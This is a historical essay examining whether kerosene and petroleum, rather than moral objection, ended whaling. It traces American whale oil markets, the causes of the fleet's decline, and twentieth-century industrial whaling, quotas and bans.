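# Kerosene and Whale Oil: Did Technology End Whaling Before Ethics Did?

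## The American whale oil trade and the story told about its end

Whaling was a major industry in the early United States. Ships from New England, especially New Bedford, Massachusetts, hunted whales in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans, and later in the Arctic, and brought home oil for lamps and machinery. The trade peaked around 1850, then shrank until it ended in the 1920s. Early in that decline, in 1859, Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania, and refiners were soon selling kerosene, a lamp fuel distilled from petroleum.

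In the popular account, kerosene was cheaper than whale oil, so people stopped buying whale oil, whalers stopped hunting, and the whales survived. Louis Stotz wrote in a 1938 history of the gas industry that the Pennsylvania oil discovery "gave kerosene to the world, and life to the few remaining whales". Messinger and Trembath defend a version of this account in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* and cite Stotz's line, which the economist William Nordhaus had quoted in his work on the history of lighting. The idea had appeared as a joke by 1861, when the magazine *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of whales in evening dress holding a ball to celebrate the new oil wells.

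Most people who repeat the story are arguing about some other industry. *The whale oil myth surfaces again* (2022), a hostile history of the story, traces it to the 1970s, when the banker Walter Wriston used it to argue against price controls on petroleum. The story is older than that, given Stotz, but its political use does seem to have begun about then. In 1992 the economist James Robbins used it to argue against environmentalism. According to PBS NewsHour's *The "Whale Oil Myth"* (2008), the environmentalist Amory Lovins has used it to argue that countries can give up fossil fuels. Paul Shapiro and other advocates of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter, cite it as a precedent for the end of livestock farming. Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) observes that "oil saved the whales" is usually more a claim about the future than about the past.

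Four separate claims sit inside the story:

1. Cheaper fuels replaced whale oil in lamps.
2. The loss of the lamp trade shrank the American whaling fleet.
3. The shrinking of that fleet ended whaling.
4. Other animal industries will end the same way once a cheaper product arrives.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Households could change their lamp fuel while factories went on buying oil from whales. The American fleet could disappear while another country's fleet grew, and Norwegians were building a new whaling industry during the decades when the American one declined. Even a correct account of whaling might be a poor guide to farming.

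### What whalers sold, and to whom

In 1788 Thomas Jefferson listed wool, leather, soap and paint among the uses of whale oil, but thought, correctly for his time, that most of it went to "lighting houses and cities". *Product Markets*, a chapter of Davis, Gallman and Gleiter's (1997) economic history of American whaling, traces how the trade later moved away from this pattern.

Whalers sold two oils, which popular accounts tend to treat as one. Sperm oil, from the sperm whale, was the finer and more expensive. Crews bailed a waxy oil from a cavity in the whale's head and boiled more oil out of its blubber. Ashore, refiners mixed the two, heated them to about 212 degrees Fahrenheit for six to ten hours, chilled the mixture to freezing point and squeezed it in sacks at two thousand pounds per square inch. About two-thirds of the volume ran out as "winter oil", which stayed liquid in the cold.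 Two more pressings drew off poorer grades and left spermaceti, a hard wax that candlemakers bought.

The cheaper product, whale oil in the strict sense, came from the blubber of baleen whales such as right whales and bowheads. It smelled bad, congealed sooner and gave a weaker light. The same whales yielded whalebone, or baleen, the flexible plates they use to strain their food. Crews rarely saved it in Jefferson's time, but by the end of the nineteenth century it was the leading product of the American fishery. Most of it went to northwestern Europe, where manufacturers wanted a strong, pliable material and tight-waisted corsets were in fashion.

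Until the 1830s most of what came from sperm whales went into lighting. Rich families burned sperm oil and spermaceti candles, but the largest demand came from lighthouses and city street lamps, which needed a bright flame. Then New England built cotton mills, and sperm oil was the best lubricant for their light, fast machinery. By 1835, on one contemporary estimate, cotton and woollen manufacturers were taking between a quarter and a third of the annual output. The superintendent of the 1860 census reckoned that each spindle used about half a gallon. At that rate, Davis and colleagues calculate, New England's cotton spindles needed about 1.4 million gallons of lubricant a year in the late 1850s, when only about 1.1 million gallons of refined sperm oil were reaching the whole American market. The mills must have bought other oils as well, so the calculation shows their demand for good lubricant,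 not their actual purchases. Still, the connection was close enough that in January 1863 the *Whalemen's Shipping List*, New Bedford's trade paper, carried a report that blamed poor sales of sperm oil on the wartime shortage of Southern cotton.

Much of the rest went abroad. American merchants exported less than 3 percent of the sperm oil catch in the 1830s, about 18 percent in the late 1840s, nearly a third in the 1850s and more than half in the early 1860s. England took nine-tenths of these exports in both 1850 and 1860, as its own whaling fleet had nearly disappeared. Davis and colleagues conclude that the mills and exports left very little sperm oil for lighting in the United States after 1845, though federal lighthouses kept burning it until 1862.

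Ordinary whale oil fits the popular picture of a household lamp fuel better than sperm oil does. For a time it was a staple in many households, and rich ones used it to light the servants' attics. Industry also used it. Railways greased locomotives with it and burned it in their headlights, miners used it in their lamps, and rope makers, steel temperers and soap makers bought it. A cheaper lamp fuel threatened only the lighting part of this business, and when kerosene came on the market, that part was already much smaller for sperm oil than for whale oil.

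### The size of the trade and its dates

In the early 1840s the fleet averaged 672 vessels and employed 16,600 seamen, according to *In Retrospect*, the closing chapter of the same book. New Bedford sent out about half of all American voyages, and contemporaries called it the richest town in the country. Writers often call whaling the fifth-largest industry in the United States, a rank that *In Prospect*, the book's opening chapter, gives for the middle of the century, measured by value of output. The 1860 census suggests that whaling had lost that rank well before the American Civil War (1861–65). Its output that year was worth almost $8 million, more than that of 583 of the country's 631 manufacturing industries, but about four dozen ranked higher.

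The fleet's later size, in five-year averages from Davis and colleagues, shows how long the decline lasted.

| Years | American whaling vessels | Yearly value of the catch (millions of 1880 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–45 | 672 | 8.8 |
| 1851–55 | 628 | 9.6 |
| 1861–65 | 374 | 4.6 |
| 1871–75 | 209 | 2.4 |
| 1881–85 | 152 | 2.2 |
| 1891–95 | 92 | 2.1 |
| 1901–05 | 40 | 0.9 |

The number of ships peaked in the 1840s and the value of the catch in the early 1850s. The trade was shrinking by the mid-1850s, a few years before Drake's well. The steepest fall came during the Civil War, when Confederate raiders attacked the whaling fleet. Between the early 1870s and the early 1890s, the number of vessels fell by more than half, but the value of the catch hardly changed because whalebone had become so much more expensive. Walter Tower, in *A History of the American Whale Fishery* (1907), called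 whaling "practically dead", though a few ships carried on. The *John R. Manta* made the last successful voyage from New Bedford in 1925, sixty-six years after Drake's well.

### The other lamp fuels

Whale oil always competed with other sources of light. American slaughterhouses produced tallow, the fat of cattle and sheep, which poor households burned in candles that gave a dim, uneven light and sagged in hot weather. The slaughterhouses also supplied pork fat, which refiners chilled and pressed to make lard oil. Early lard oil clogged lamps, but in the late 1830s soap makers in Cincinnati found that heating lard with soda alkali produced an oil that flowed properly. In 1862 this oil replaced sperm oil in the lighthouses. The process also yielded stearic acid, which candlemakers used to make hard "adamantine" candles that competed with spermaceti candles.

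Camphene was redistilled turpentine. From the 1830s, makers often mixed it with alcohol and sold it as "burning fluid"; a Boston merchant patented an early recipe in 1834. It could explode, but it gave a bright light without the smell of whale oil or the black smoke that Financial History (2021) attributes to whale oil.

Coal gas reached only people who lived near a gasworks. Companies heated coal, collected the gas and piped it to street lamps and houses. The first in the United States was a Baltimore firm chartered in 1816. New Bedford got its own plant in 1853, and the gas company's first two presidents came from prominent whaling families.

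Kerosene is also older than the Pennsylvania wells. The Canadian geologist Abraham Gesner worked out a way to distil it in the 1840s, and in the 1850s American firms that had been looking for a lubricant made it from coal and sold it as coal oil. It lubricated machinery poorly by itself, but it burned well, cost less than whale oil and was much safer than camphene. Petroleum gave refiners a far more plentiful raw material for a fuel that customers already knew.

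So a buyer in the 1850s had several ways to light a room without whale oil. Burton Folsom, in a 1988 essay praising the Standard Oil company, wrote that before 1870 only the rich could afford whale oil and candles and that everyone else went to bed early. *The whale oil myth surfaces again* rejects this as "completely unsupported", and the products then on sale support that objection. The first of the four claims is more plausible about cheaper fuels in general than about kerosene alone.

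### Whether anyone objected to the killing

Histories of the American trade record no organised campaign on the whales' behalf, whether by society, petition or boycott of whale oil. The claim that technology ended the cruelty of whaling after moral argument had failed assumes that people had made the argument, and very few in nineteenth-century America did so in public. AmericanStudier (2018), in *Whaling Histories*, finds sustained thought about whales' rights "almost entirely absent" from the period, and contrasts this with slavery and the treatment of Native Americans, which did provoke such debate. Davis and colleagues likewise remark that nobody then needed to justify whaling on anything but economic grounds. Quakers dominated the early industry, although their faith forbade violence against people.

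The best-known exception is a letter signed "Polar Whale", which appeared in *The Friend* on 15 October 1850. The missionary Samuel Damon published the newspaper in Honolulu, and it carried news for whaling crews. Harper reprints the letter in *A bowhead whale's appeal*. In 1848 Captain Thomas Roys had taken a whaler north through the Bering Strait and found bowheads that were slow, fat and easy to approach. Fifty ships followed in 1849 and killed about 500 whales, and in 1850 more than a hundred ships killed about 2,000. The letter's anonymous author, writing as a bowhead, complains that the hunters have spared "no age or sex", names the American home ports painted on their ships and several of the families who sailed them, and asks, "Must our race become extinct?"

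The letter complains that the killing is cruel and that it may wipe out the species. It proposes no law and no change in what people buy, and appeals only to unnamed "friends and allies" of the whale. Costello's *On Hunting Whales* treats the letter as exceptional and calls the moral objectors of the time outliers. The letter is good evidence that someone in a whaling port could see the hunt as murder and find an editor willing to print that view, but it is not evidence of a movement.

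Herman Melville took up the question of extinction a year later in *Moby-Dick*. In one chapter, the narrator considers whether whales can survive such a hunt, compares them with the vanishing bison of the American prairie, and concludes that the species will last because whales can retreat into the polar ice. The literary scholar Jamie Jones reads the novel as a whole more darkly, describing it in *The long afterlife of whaling* (Heckel, 2023) as a critique of resource extraction that looks ahead to a world without whales. On either reading, the chapter is about whether whales will run out, not whether it is wrong to kill them.

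Whalers felt more for the animals they hunted than the lack of protest would suggest. Wadewitz (2019), in *The American Animal Welfare Movement and Pacific Whaling*, found frequent admiration for the animals' intelligence and loyalty in whalers' journals and published narratives. Francis Olmsted, aboard a whaler in 1840, watched a school of pilot whales stay around a wounded companion as the boats towed it in, and thought that they sympathised with its agony. The Reverend Henry Cheever wrote that a right whale with young to protect was "bold as a lion". Wadewitz connects such passages with the animal welfare movement then forming in the United States, which taught a "gospel of kindness" through Sunday schools and children's books. Her evidence comes mostly from literate white Americans, a minority on ships that also recruited in the Azores, Cape Verde, Hawaii and New Zealand. The movement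 was also concerned mainly with domesticated animals, which its members lived among.

This sentiment did not slow the hunt. Whalemen earned a "lay", a fixed share of the voyage's proceeds, instead of wages, so letting a whale go cost every man on board money. The danger of the work also hardened them. Wadewitz suggests, more tentatively, that men who could not strike back at their officers or at one another took out their anger on animals. Whalers also exploited the whales' affection for one another. By the 1840s American crews were attacking gray whales on their birthing grounds because, as one whaler noted in his journal, a mother "will not readily desert her offspring".

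## Why American whaling declined: cheaper fuels, scarce whales, war, taxes and wages

Walter Tower thought in 1907 that Drake's well had doomed American whaling. Davis and colleagues put the turning point earlier, in the 1850s, when whale products lost most of the American lighting and lubrication market to other goods. Their estimates of what Americans bought, drawn from census and trade returns, are as follows.

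| Home sales (millions of dollars) | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined whale and fish oils | 7.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Lard and other animal oils | 1.6 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Coal oil and petroleum products | 0 | 6.4 | 13.3 |
| Manufactured gas | 1.9 | 12.0 | 32.0 |
| Share of whale and fish oils | 67% | 21% | 6% |

### Gas, coal oil and petroleum

Petroleum can explain almost none of the market share that whalers lost before 1860. The census year ended in May 1860, nine months after Drake struck oil, and the mineral oil sold that year was almost certainly made from coal. Gas took far more of the market than coal oil did. American gas companies had tried several raw materials, including whale oil, which one New York firm gave up after a year because it cost too much. Coal was cheaper, but the best process needed cannel coal from Britain, which carried a duty of $1.75 a ton until Congress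 cut it to 40 cents in 1846. The New York Gas Company switched to coal in 1849 and lowered its rate from 70 cents per hundred cubic feet to 60 and eventually to 40. Whalers lost the gas companies as customers, and then lost households in the towns, which could now afford gas.

Whalers did better in the 1850s than the table suggests. Sales of refined whale and fish oils fell by only about a fifth during the decade, while the whole market grew two and a half times, so the oils lost share mostly because the market's growth went to other products. Their true share was lower than shown, though, because the table leaves out candles and camphene. Owners were also doing well. In *Profits*, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) estimated that yearly returns on New Bedford voyages, after deducting interest, insurance and wear on the ship, averaged 9.5 percent for voyages that ended in the 1840s and 15.3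 percent for those that ended in the 1850s. If old ships are valued as new, the average still rises, but only from 5.5 to 8.1 percent.

Coal oil and then petroleum hurt American whaling. In July 1861 the *Whalemen's Shipping List* blamed coal oil for a "most ruinous effect" on the trade and reported that whale oil that cost 60 cents to produce now sold for 40. Whalers could not compete with petroleum. A successful whaler might bring home four thousand barrels after three or four years at sea, while a single Pennsylvania well pumped three thousand in a day. In its first six years the petroleum industry produced more oil than American whalers landed between 1816 and 1905. At Philadelphia wholesale prices, a gallon of whale oil cost about twice as much as refined petroleum in the 1860s, four times as much in the 1870s and nearly eight times as much in the 1890s.

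Petroleum took longer to replace whale products in machinery. The best early petroleum lubricants were mixed with sperm or whale oil, which probably explains why sperm oil output shrank more slowly than whale oil output. Refiners then learned to improve petroleum with vegetable oils, and by the mid-1880s they could make good lubricants from mineral oils alone. Only one lubricant listed in the 1880 census still contained sperm oil, and it was 95 percent petroleum. Sperm whalers could not rely on exports for long either, because England was also buying American petroleum. Kerosene lamps therefore account for only part of the lost demand, since gas had already taken some customers and cheaper lubricants took most of those who were left.

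McCollough and Check (2010), in *The Baleen Whales' Saving Grace*, give petroleum a larger role. They conclude that if petroleum products had reached the market some years later, rising incomes and industrial growth would have kept whalers hunting a shrinking population of baleen whales, perhaps beyond what it could sustain. That is plausible for lubricants, but gas and coal oil were already taking the lighting market. Davis and colleagues suspect that coal products would have put the fleet out of business even without petroleum, but they think it is impossible to know.

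### The tax on alcohol

The historian Bill Kovarik gives Congress much of the credit for kerosene's success. In his account, camphene mixed with alcohol was the leading lamp fuel of the 1850s, and a wartime tax destroyed its market. Congress taxed distilled spirits at 20 cents a gallon in 1862 and had raised the rate to $2 by 1865, with no exemption for alcohol burned in lamps. Makers of a cheap fuel could not absorb that increase. The war also cut northern makers off from the pine forests of the Carolinas, where they got most of their turpentine for camphene.

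Camphene was a serious competitor to whale oil. In the 1850s the turpentine used to make it became cheaper than whale oil, and by 1860 camphene made up almost a tenth of the value of the main lighting and lubricating products. But Kovarik's figure of 90 million gallons or more a year is hard to reconcile with the census, which valued the output of camphene and burning fluid in 1860 at $2.6 million. Together, the two figures imply a price of about 3 cents a gallon, at a time when crude whale oil sold for 50 cents. Adding the value of all the distilled turpentine in the census raises the implied price to only 10 cents. The census may have missed alcohol that dealers bought from distillers and mixed in themselves, but the gap is very large.

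The tax cannot explain the decline of whaling. Whale oil had lost most of its market share before Congress imposed the tax, and a tax on a competing fuel should have helped whalers. But the tax does weaken the claim that kerosene won the lamp trade on price alone, because it gave kerosene government help against camphene.

### What prices reveal

The fleet could have shrunk because customers left or because whaling became harder or more expensive. Whalers should have sold less oil in either case, but the price should have fallen in the first case and risen in the second, as the remaining buyers competed for less oil. Both can happen at once, and then the price shows only which effect was stronger.

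Sperm oil output declined mainly because supply shrank until about 1860, and mainly because demand fell after that. Davis and colleagues found that output fell by 44 percent between 1836–40 and 1856–60 while the real price rose by 64 percent. Between 1856–60 and 1901–05, output fell by another 79 percent and the real price also fell, by 54 percent.

The market for whale oil turned a little later. Output fell by almost two-thirds between 1846–50 and 1861–65, and the real price rose. It is unclear by how much, because the closing chapter of the 1997 book gives nearly 170 percent, while the book's own price table shows an increase from $14.37 to $20.35 a barrel, or 42 percent. Even the smaller rise suggests that output fell because of supply rather than weaker demand, although the last of those years were war years. The price then fell and stayed steady, averaging $15.39 in both the early 1870s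 and the late 1890s, while output dropped by more than nine-tenths. Whaling was a competitive business, and owners who could not cover their costs sold their ships or left them in port, so a loss of customers could shrink the fleet without pushing the price down much further.

Cheaper fuels were partly a response to the early rise in whale oil prices. In January 1851, with unsold barrels sitting on the New Bedford docks, the *Whalemen's Shipping List* complained that the high price "has forced many substitutes into the market". Whatever made whaling more expensive before 1860 therefore also helped bring about the new fuels.

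### Whether the whales ran out

A shortage of whales is an obvious possible cause of the decline. In the chemist Ugo Bardi's account, hunters killed whales faster than the animals could reproduce, so output rose, peaked and fell much as it does in an oil field. McCollough and Check quote Bardi's view that falling numbers made whaling "progressively more expensive and difficult". They blame petroleum for the final collapse but agree that dwindling stocks drove up prices in the 1850s.

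New Bedford's voyage records seem at first to strongly support the idea that whales became scarce. Davis and colleagues built an index of each voyage's catch relative to the labour and shipping used. It fell from about 1.2 in the 1820s to 0.9 by the mid-1830s, stayed there until 1850, and then fell to about 0.4 by the end of the Civil War. Whalers also kept moving to new grounds, as they would if the old ones were running out of whales.

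Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, tested whether hunting had made whales scarce by comparing the number killed with the number alive before intensive hunting. The comparison suggests that sperm whales were not seriously depleted. Biologists writing between 1977 and 1983 put the original population at 1.8 to 2.4 million. Using the oil landed and an allowance for whales that escaped and died, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter estimate that all the whaling nations together killed between 184,000 and 331,000 over the century. Even the biggest American catch, in 1837, took less than half a percent of the original stock. The average oil yield per whale also did not fall between the 1810s and the 1920s, whereas heavy hunting should have lowered it by leaving a younger population of smaller animals. There are signs of scarcity in the western Indian Ocean and the Sea of Japan, but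 the whales there may have become warier rather than fewer.

Baleen whales fared worse. Whalers killed about 180,000 of an original 367,000 or more, and the losses were uneven:

- **Gray whales:** Americans killed about 8,200 of the 15,000 to 20,000 off California, mostly females on their calving grounds, and many orphaned calves starved. But gray whales probably never supplied as much as 6 percent of the year's whale oil.
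- **Western Arctic bowheads:** whalers took about 18,700 from a population of perhaps 30,000, and only about 3,000 remained by 1915. Davis and colleagues see no clear fall in the catch for a given effort before the 1880s. That depends on setting aside the first two seasons, 1849 and 1850, when the hunting was exceptionally good. With them included, the average catch fell by more than a third between the 1850s and the 1870s.
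- **Right whales:** the evidence is poorest here, and the kill may have been heaviest. On the chapter's rough figures, right whales and Atlantic bowheads together numbered about 177,000, and whalers killed up to 118,000 of them, though births replaced some of these over the century.

In a second test, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Productivity*, ran regressions on 2,935 New Bedford voyages that sailed between 1821 and 1897 to see whether catches were poorer where earlier hunting had been heavier, after allowing for the ship, the ocean, the length of the voyage and other differences. They found no such effect for baleen whales. One version of the calculation found a small effect for sperm whales, equal to a loss of about half a percent a year in the Pacific, but it shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance when they changed a single term. Crowding by other ships made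 almost no difference.

These results are strong evidence against a general shortage of whales, but weaker evidence about particular grounds. The regressions measure hunting pressure across whole oceans, so they would miss the damage if a captain left an exhausted ground for a fresh one in the same ocean. They might also show no effect for baleen whales because ships went where the hunting was good. And all the explanations together, including those about whales, account for only 12 percent of the drop in productivity between the 1820s and the 1830s. Davis and colleagues allow that whalers may have overhunted right whales in the North Pacific. Bardi could be right about some of the grounds that supplied the cheaper oil, even if not about the fleet as a whole.

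### Better work ashore

The same regressions give stronger evidence that wages mattered. Voyages were less productive in years when pay on land was higher, probably because factories, railways and building sites hired away the better men. Between 1820 and 1896, the real wage index for common labourers varied over a range of 86 points. The estimates imply that a rise of that size would lower a voyage's productivity index by about 0.4, compared with an average of 0.7. Between 1840 and 1866, crews came to include more "greenhands", men who had never been to sea, and more men who could not read. Owners responded by fitting rigging that needed fewer skilled sailors.

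Davis and colleagues call this argument indirect and want more evidence before anyone embraces it enthusiastically. The regressions allow for a general trend, but the effect they attribute to wages may partly come from other gradual changes over the same decades. Still, the explanation fits the prices. Whaling needed a lot of labour for each barrel of oil, so a tight labour market would raise its costs, and those costs did rise while the industry was expanding. The explanation also fits what happened abroad. British whaling had prospered while it could hire Shetland islanders who had few other ways to earn money, and the Norwegians who later took over the trade came from a country with a growing population and little industry.

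Investors, like workers, left whaling for industries on land. In February 1873 the *Whalemen's Shipping List* wrote that owners were selling their ships because whaling had become too hazardous and uncertain when capital could be invested more safely ashore. It noted that two large cotton mills in New Bedford were producing goods worth nearly as much as a whole year's imports from the fishery.

### War, ice and the ships nobody replaced

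The Civil War also shrank the whaling fleet suddenly. Early in the war the Union navy bought about forty old vessels, most of them whalers, filled them with stone and sank them to obstruct Southern harbours. Confederate cruisers destroyed roughly fifty more. The *Alabama* began burning whalers off the Azores in 1862, and the *Shenandoah* burned some twenty in and around the Bering Strait in June 1865, after the main Confederate armies had surrendered.

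Then, in September 1871, ice trapped almost the entire Western Arctic fleet off the north coast of Alaska. The captains abandoned thirty-two ships (McCollough and Check count thirty-three), including twenty-one from New Bedford, and 1,219 people made their way south. The ships and cargoes were worth about $1.5 million. The brothers George and Matthew Howland lost three ships, about a third of their fleet, and had insured none of them.

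The war and the ice removed more than 120 ships, but the average size of the fleet fell by more than 400 between the early 1850s and the early 1870s, so most of the missing ships left in other ways. Disasters on this scale need not ruin an industry with good prospects, because owners can buy or build replacements. Whalers had good reason to do so for a while, because the shortage of ships and oil made voyages very profitable. New Bedford voyages ending in 1864 earned 46.5 percent a year, and those ending in 1865 earned 32 percent.

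The boom did not last. The real price of whale oil fell by more than 40 percent between 1865 and 1867, and Davis and colleagues put the average return at 5 percent in 1867 and below zero in both 1870 and 1872. The *Lagoda*, one of New Bedford's most profitable whalers, earned her owners an average of about 45 percent a year on nine voyages between 1841 and 1873, before some of the costs that the 1997 estimates deduct. Of her next three voyages, two lost money and the other made $6,414. By January 1874, according to the trade paper, an offer to buy a whaler was more tempting than a proposal to fit one out. Of the nineteen whalers lying in New Bedford a year earlier, only five had since gone whaling. The raiders and the ice sped up the decline, but owners had stopped wanting ships for other reasons, chiefly cheap petroleum.

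### Whalebone and the last ships

Those who stayed in the business increasingly did so for whalebone. Its real price rose almost fifteenfold between 1854 and 1904. Corset fashions contributed, but Davis and colleagues think the price rose mainly because falling demand for oil had idled so many ships that whalebone became scarce. The price doubled between 1875 and 1877, and New Bedford voyages that ended in 1877 earned a 50 percent return. By 1900 whalebone made up about three-fifths of the value of the American catch. Davis and colleagues estimate that it kept the industry going for at least fifteen years after the oil markets had nearly collapsed.

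Cheap kerosene therefore did not protect bowheads. Whalers could now afford to hunt them for their baleen even when the oil was worth little, and they kept hunting as the population shrank. The baleen market collapsed around 1908, when manufacturers introduced flexible steel and women's fashions changed. McCollough and Check report that only one American whaling ship sailed to the western Arctic in 1915, with no recorded catch.

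## What ended whaling in the twentieth century: substitutes, depletion, law or moral protest

While New Bedford's owners were selling their ships, Norwegians were building a whaling industry that would kill far more whales than the American one had. The whales they first hunted, off Norway's northern coast, gave inferior oil and almost worthless baleen, and petroleum had already weakened the market for whale oil. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Modern Whaling*, explain the Norwegians' success by their low costs. The whales were plentiful and close to shore, and around 1868 an average Norwegian worker earned about $137 a year, compared with about $465 for a common labourer in the United States.

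### Steam, cannon and margarine

These whales were rorquals, a family of large, fast whales that includes the blue, the fin and the sei. Crews under sail mostly left them alone because a harpooned rorqual could swamp a rowing boat or drag it out of sight of its ship, and a dead one sank. In the 1890s men from a Scottish steamer got three harpoons into a blue whale, which towed three boats and the 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours before the lines broke. Thomas Roys, who had opened the Arctic bowhead grounds, built a cannon that could kill rorquals, but on the first voyage with it his men shot fifty-two whales and lost them all.

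The Norwegian inventor Svend Foyn solved both problems and was hunting successfully by 1868. He mounted a cannon in the bow of a small, fast steamer that a crew of six could work, and fired a heavy harpoon that carried an explosive charge. The harpoon's cable, five inches thick, ran up to the mast and down to springs in the hold, so it gave like a fishing rod when the whale pulled. A steam winch kept the carcass from sinking, and from the 1880s whalers also pumped dead whales full of compressed air.

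By 1904 whalers had killed about 18,000 whales off northern Norway. That year Norway banned whaling along its coast after protests from conservationists, people who lived near the polluting whaling stations, and above all fishermen, who wrongly believed that killing fin whales would make the herring disappear. The whalers went elsewhere, and in the same year they set up their first Antarctic station, on the island of South Georgia.

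The industry also found a much bigger market. The Norwegians' main customers had been Scottish jute mills, but early in the twentieth century chemists learned to hydrogenate oils, adding hydrogen to a liquid fat so that it sets solid. Hydrogenated whale oil was white and had no fishy smell or taste, so makers of soap and margarine could use it. After a further improvement in 1929, manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone. Sperm oil is chemically a wax and cannot be hydrogenated, so the two oils continued to have different customers and were eventually replaced by different substitutes.

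The last big change was the factory ship, which processed whales that smaller catcher boats brought to it. Early factory ships had to anchor in sheltered bays, mostly in British territory, where governors limited licences and forbade the killing of calves. In 1925 the *Lancing* went south with a stern ramp for hauling whole whales on deck. Whalers could now work on the open sea, beyond the reach of British rules. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales in 1925 to 40,201 in 1931, almost three-quarters of them blue whales. This produced more oil than the market could take, and Norway halted its fleet for a season. By 1937–38 the Antarctic catch had reached 46,039.

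### The size of the catch

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) gives the first full count of the century's industrial catch. It estimates that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. The table compares these figures with Davis and colleagues' estimates for the nineteenth-century hunt.

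| Whales killed | Nineteenth century, mostly under sail | 1900–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm whales | 184,000–331,000 | 761,523 |
| Fin whales | very few | 874,068 |
| Other large whales | about 180,000 | about 1.3 million |
| All | 364,000–511,000 | nearly 2.9 million |

The twentieth-century total is about six to eight times the earlier one. Whalers killed many more even of the sperm whales that kerosene is supposed to have saved. According to Resilience, they took more sperm whales in the 1950s than in the first half of the nineteenth century. The third claim in the popular story, that whaling ended when the American fleet shrank, is therefore false.

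Rocha and colleagues had to correct the official record for Soviet fraud. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales but left some 179,000 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission, which whaling nations had set up in 1946 to manage the hunt. The fraud began to come out in 1993, when a Russian government adviser told an American biologist about the false figures. NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) describes how former Soviet biologists had secretly kept copies of the real records. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers reported killing 11 right whales but actually killed 762.

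The sociologist Richard York argued in a 2017 article that fossil fuels did more to expand whaling than to replace it. According to Dello-Iacovo's summary in *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* (2022), York reasoned that fossil fuels made it cheaper to hunt, kill and transport whales, and that industry found new uses for whales, such as margarine. The journalist Ed Conway makes a similar point about diesel ships and deadlier harpoons in *Kerosene did not save the sperm whale* (2024).

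York and Conway are right about the role of engine-powered ships, with two qualifications. Foyn's catchers ran on steam, so the rorqual hunt began with coal and only later came to depend on petroleum. Engines alone would not have created a market for millions of barrels of oil; that also required hydrogenation and a European shortage of fats. Messinger and Trembath, who defend the popular story, accept that fossil fuels made industrial whaling possible but disagree with York and Conway about what stopped it.

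### Running out of whales

The simplest explanation is that whalers ran out of whales. Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren’t sufficient to solve environmental problems* attributes the hunt's decline to this, though it credits the later ban with saving the surviving whales. The evidence for depletion is much stronger for twentieth-century whaling than for the American fleet. The oil yield per sperm whale had held steady in the age of sail, but the yield per whale collapsed in the twentieth century. Walter Hickel, the American interior secretary, wrote in Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970) that 43,000 whales had given 3.5 million barrels of oil in 1930–31, while 52,000 gave only 1.5 million in 1966–67. The yield fell from about 81 barrels a whale to 29, mostly because whalers had depleted the largest species and moved on to smaller ones.

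The International Whaling Commission set Antarctic quotas in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fins, two and a half humpbacks or six seis. With no separate limit for each species, the quotas encouraged whalers to hunt the most valuable one until it was scarce and then start on the next. Any member could also escape a new rule by objecting to it. In 1954 a single Dutch objection defeated a plan to protect blue whales in part of the Antarctic. The Commission did not fully protect blue whales until 1965, when few were left. The Antarctic catch of fin whales fell from more than 30,000 a year in the early 1960s to about 2,500 by 1970.

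The economists Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, argue that these rules hardly mattered. The official catch statistics they use peak at 66,026 whales in 1961–62 and then fall for twenty years before the Commission voted for a ban. After 1962 the Antarctic fleets regularly caught less than their quota, so the quota cannot have been limiting their catch. Schneider and Pearce also used regressions to look for the main influences on catches between the early 1950s and the 1970s, considering the national income of the whaling countries, the prices of whale oil and of its vegetable and mineral substitutes, whale numbers, environmental activism and regulation. Income and whale numbers had the most influence, and regulation had very little. They conclude that whaling would probably have shrunk greatly without the ban, though it might not have ended.

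This is good evidence that the early quotas were useless, but it does not show that a strict ban would have failed, because the quotas were too loose to test that and the period studied ends before the ban began. The figures also leave out the unreported Soviet catch. The result for income is harder to interpret, because incomes rose fairly steadily over these decades, as did other things that might have reduced whaling. Schneider and Pearce suggest that people in richer countries came to want whales alive, for watching and for conservation. If so, part of the effect they attribute to income is a change in public attitudes, which is close to what campaigners say happened.

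Depletion also doesn't explain why whaling nations resisted limits for so long. In 1971, fleets that had run short of large whales began hunting minkes, the smallest of the commercial species. The Commission set an Antarctic quota of 5,000 minkes for the 1973–74 season, but Japan and the Soviet Union objected and took 7,713 between them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Not Saving the Whales* (1975) passed on a report that both countries had decided it made more economic sense to hunt the whales to extinction and then convert the ships than to keep the fleets going on small catches.

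York thought the threat of regulation created a similar motive. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, he wrote that whalers who had invested in ships had "an extra incentive to catch as many whales as possible" before new limits arrived. Scarcity made the business smaller and poorer, but owners who had already paid for their ships could still gain by hunting the remaining whales.

### Whether substitutes came before the law

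Messinger and Trembath argue that fossil fuels saved the whales twice, first through gas and kerosene and then, in the twentieth century, through synthetic replacements for sperm oil. They say governments could ban whaling only because chemists, many employed by oil companies, had already made whale products unnecessary. Conway argues that the bans came first and the resulting shortage pushed industry to find replacements. Messinger and Trembath place the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz on Conway's side. That fits Fressoz's general argument in *More and More and More* (2024) that new energy sources have added to old ones rather than replaced them.

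The dispute turns largely on dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1939 | A Gulf Oil chemist receives three patents on sulphur-treated sperm oil and artificial equivalents |
| 1961–62 | The reported world catch peaks |
| July 1970 | The United States proposes to list more whales as endangered |
| December 1970 | The American listing and import ban take effect |
| 1971 | Lubricant makers report on replacements for sperm oil |
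| 1972 and 1973 | Congress passes the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Endangered Species Act |
| 1982 | The International Whaling Commission votes to halt commercial whaling from 1986 |

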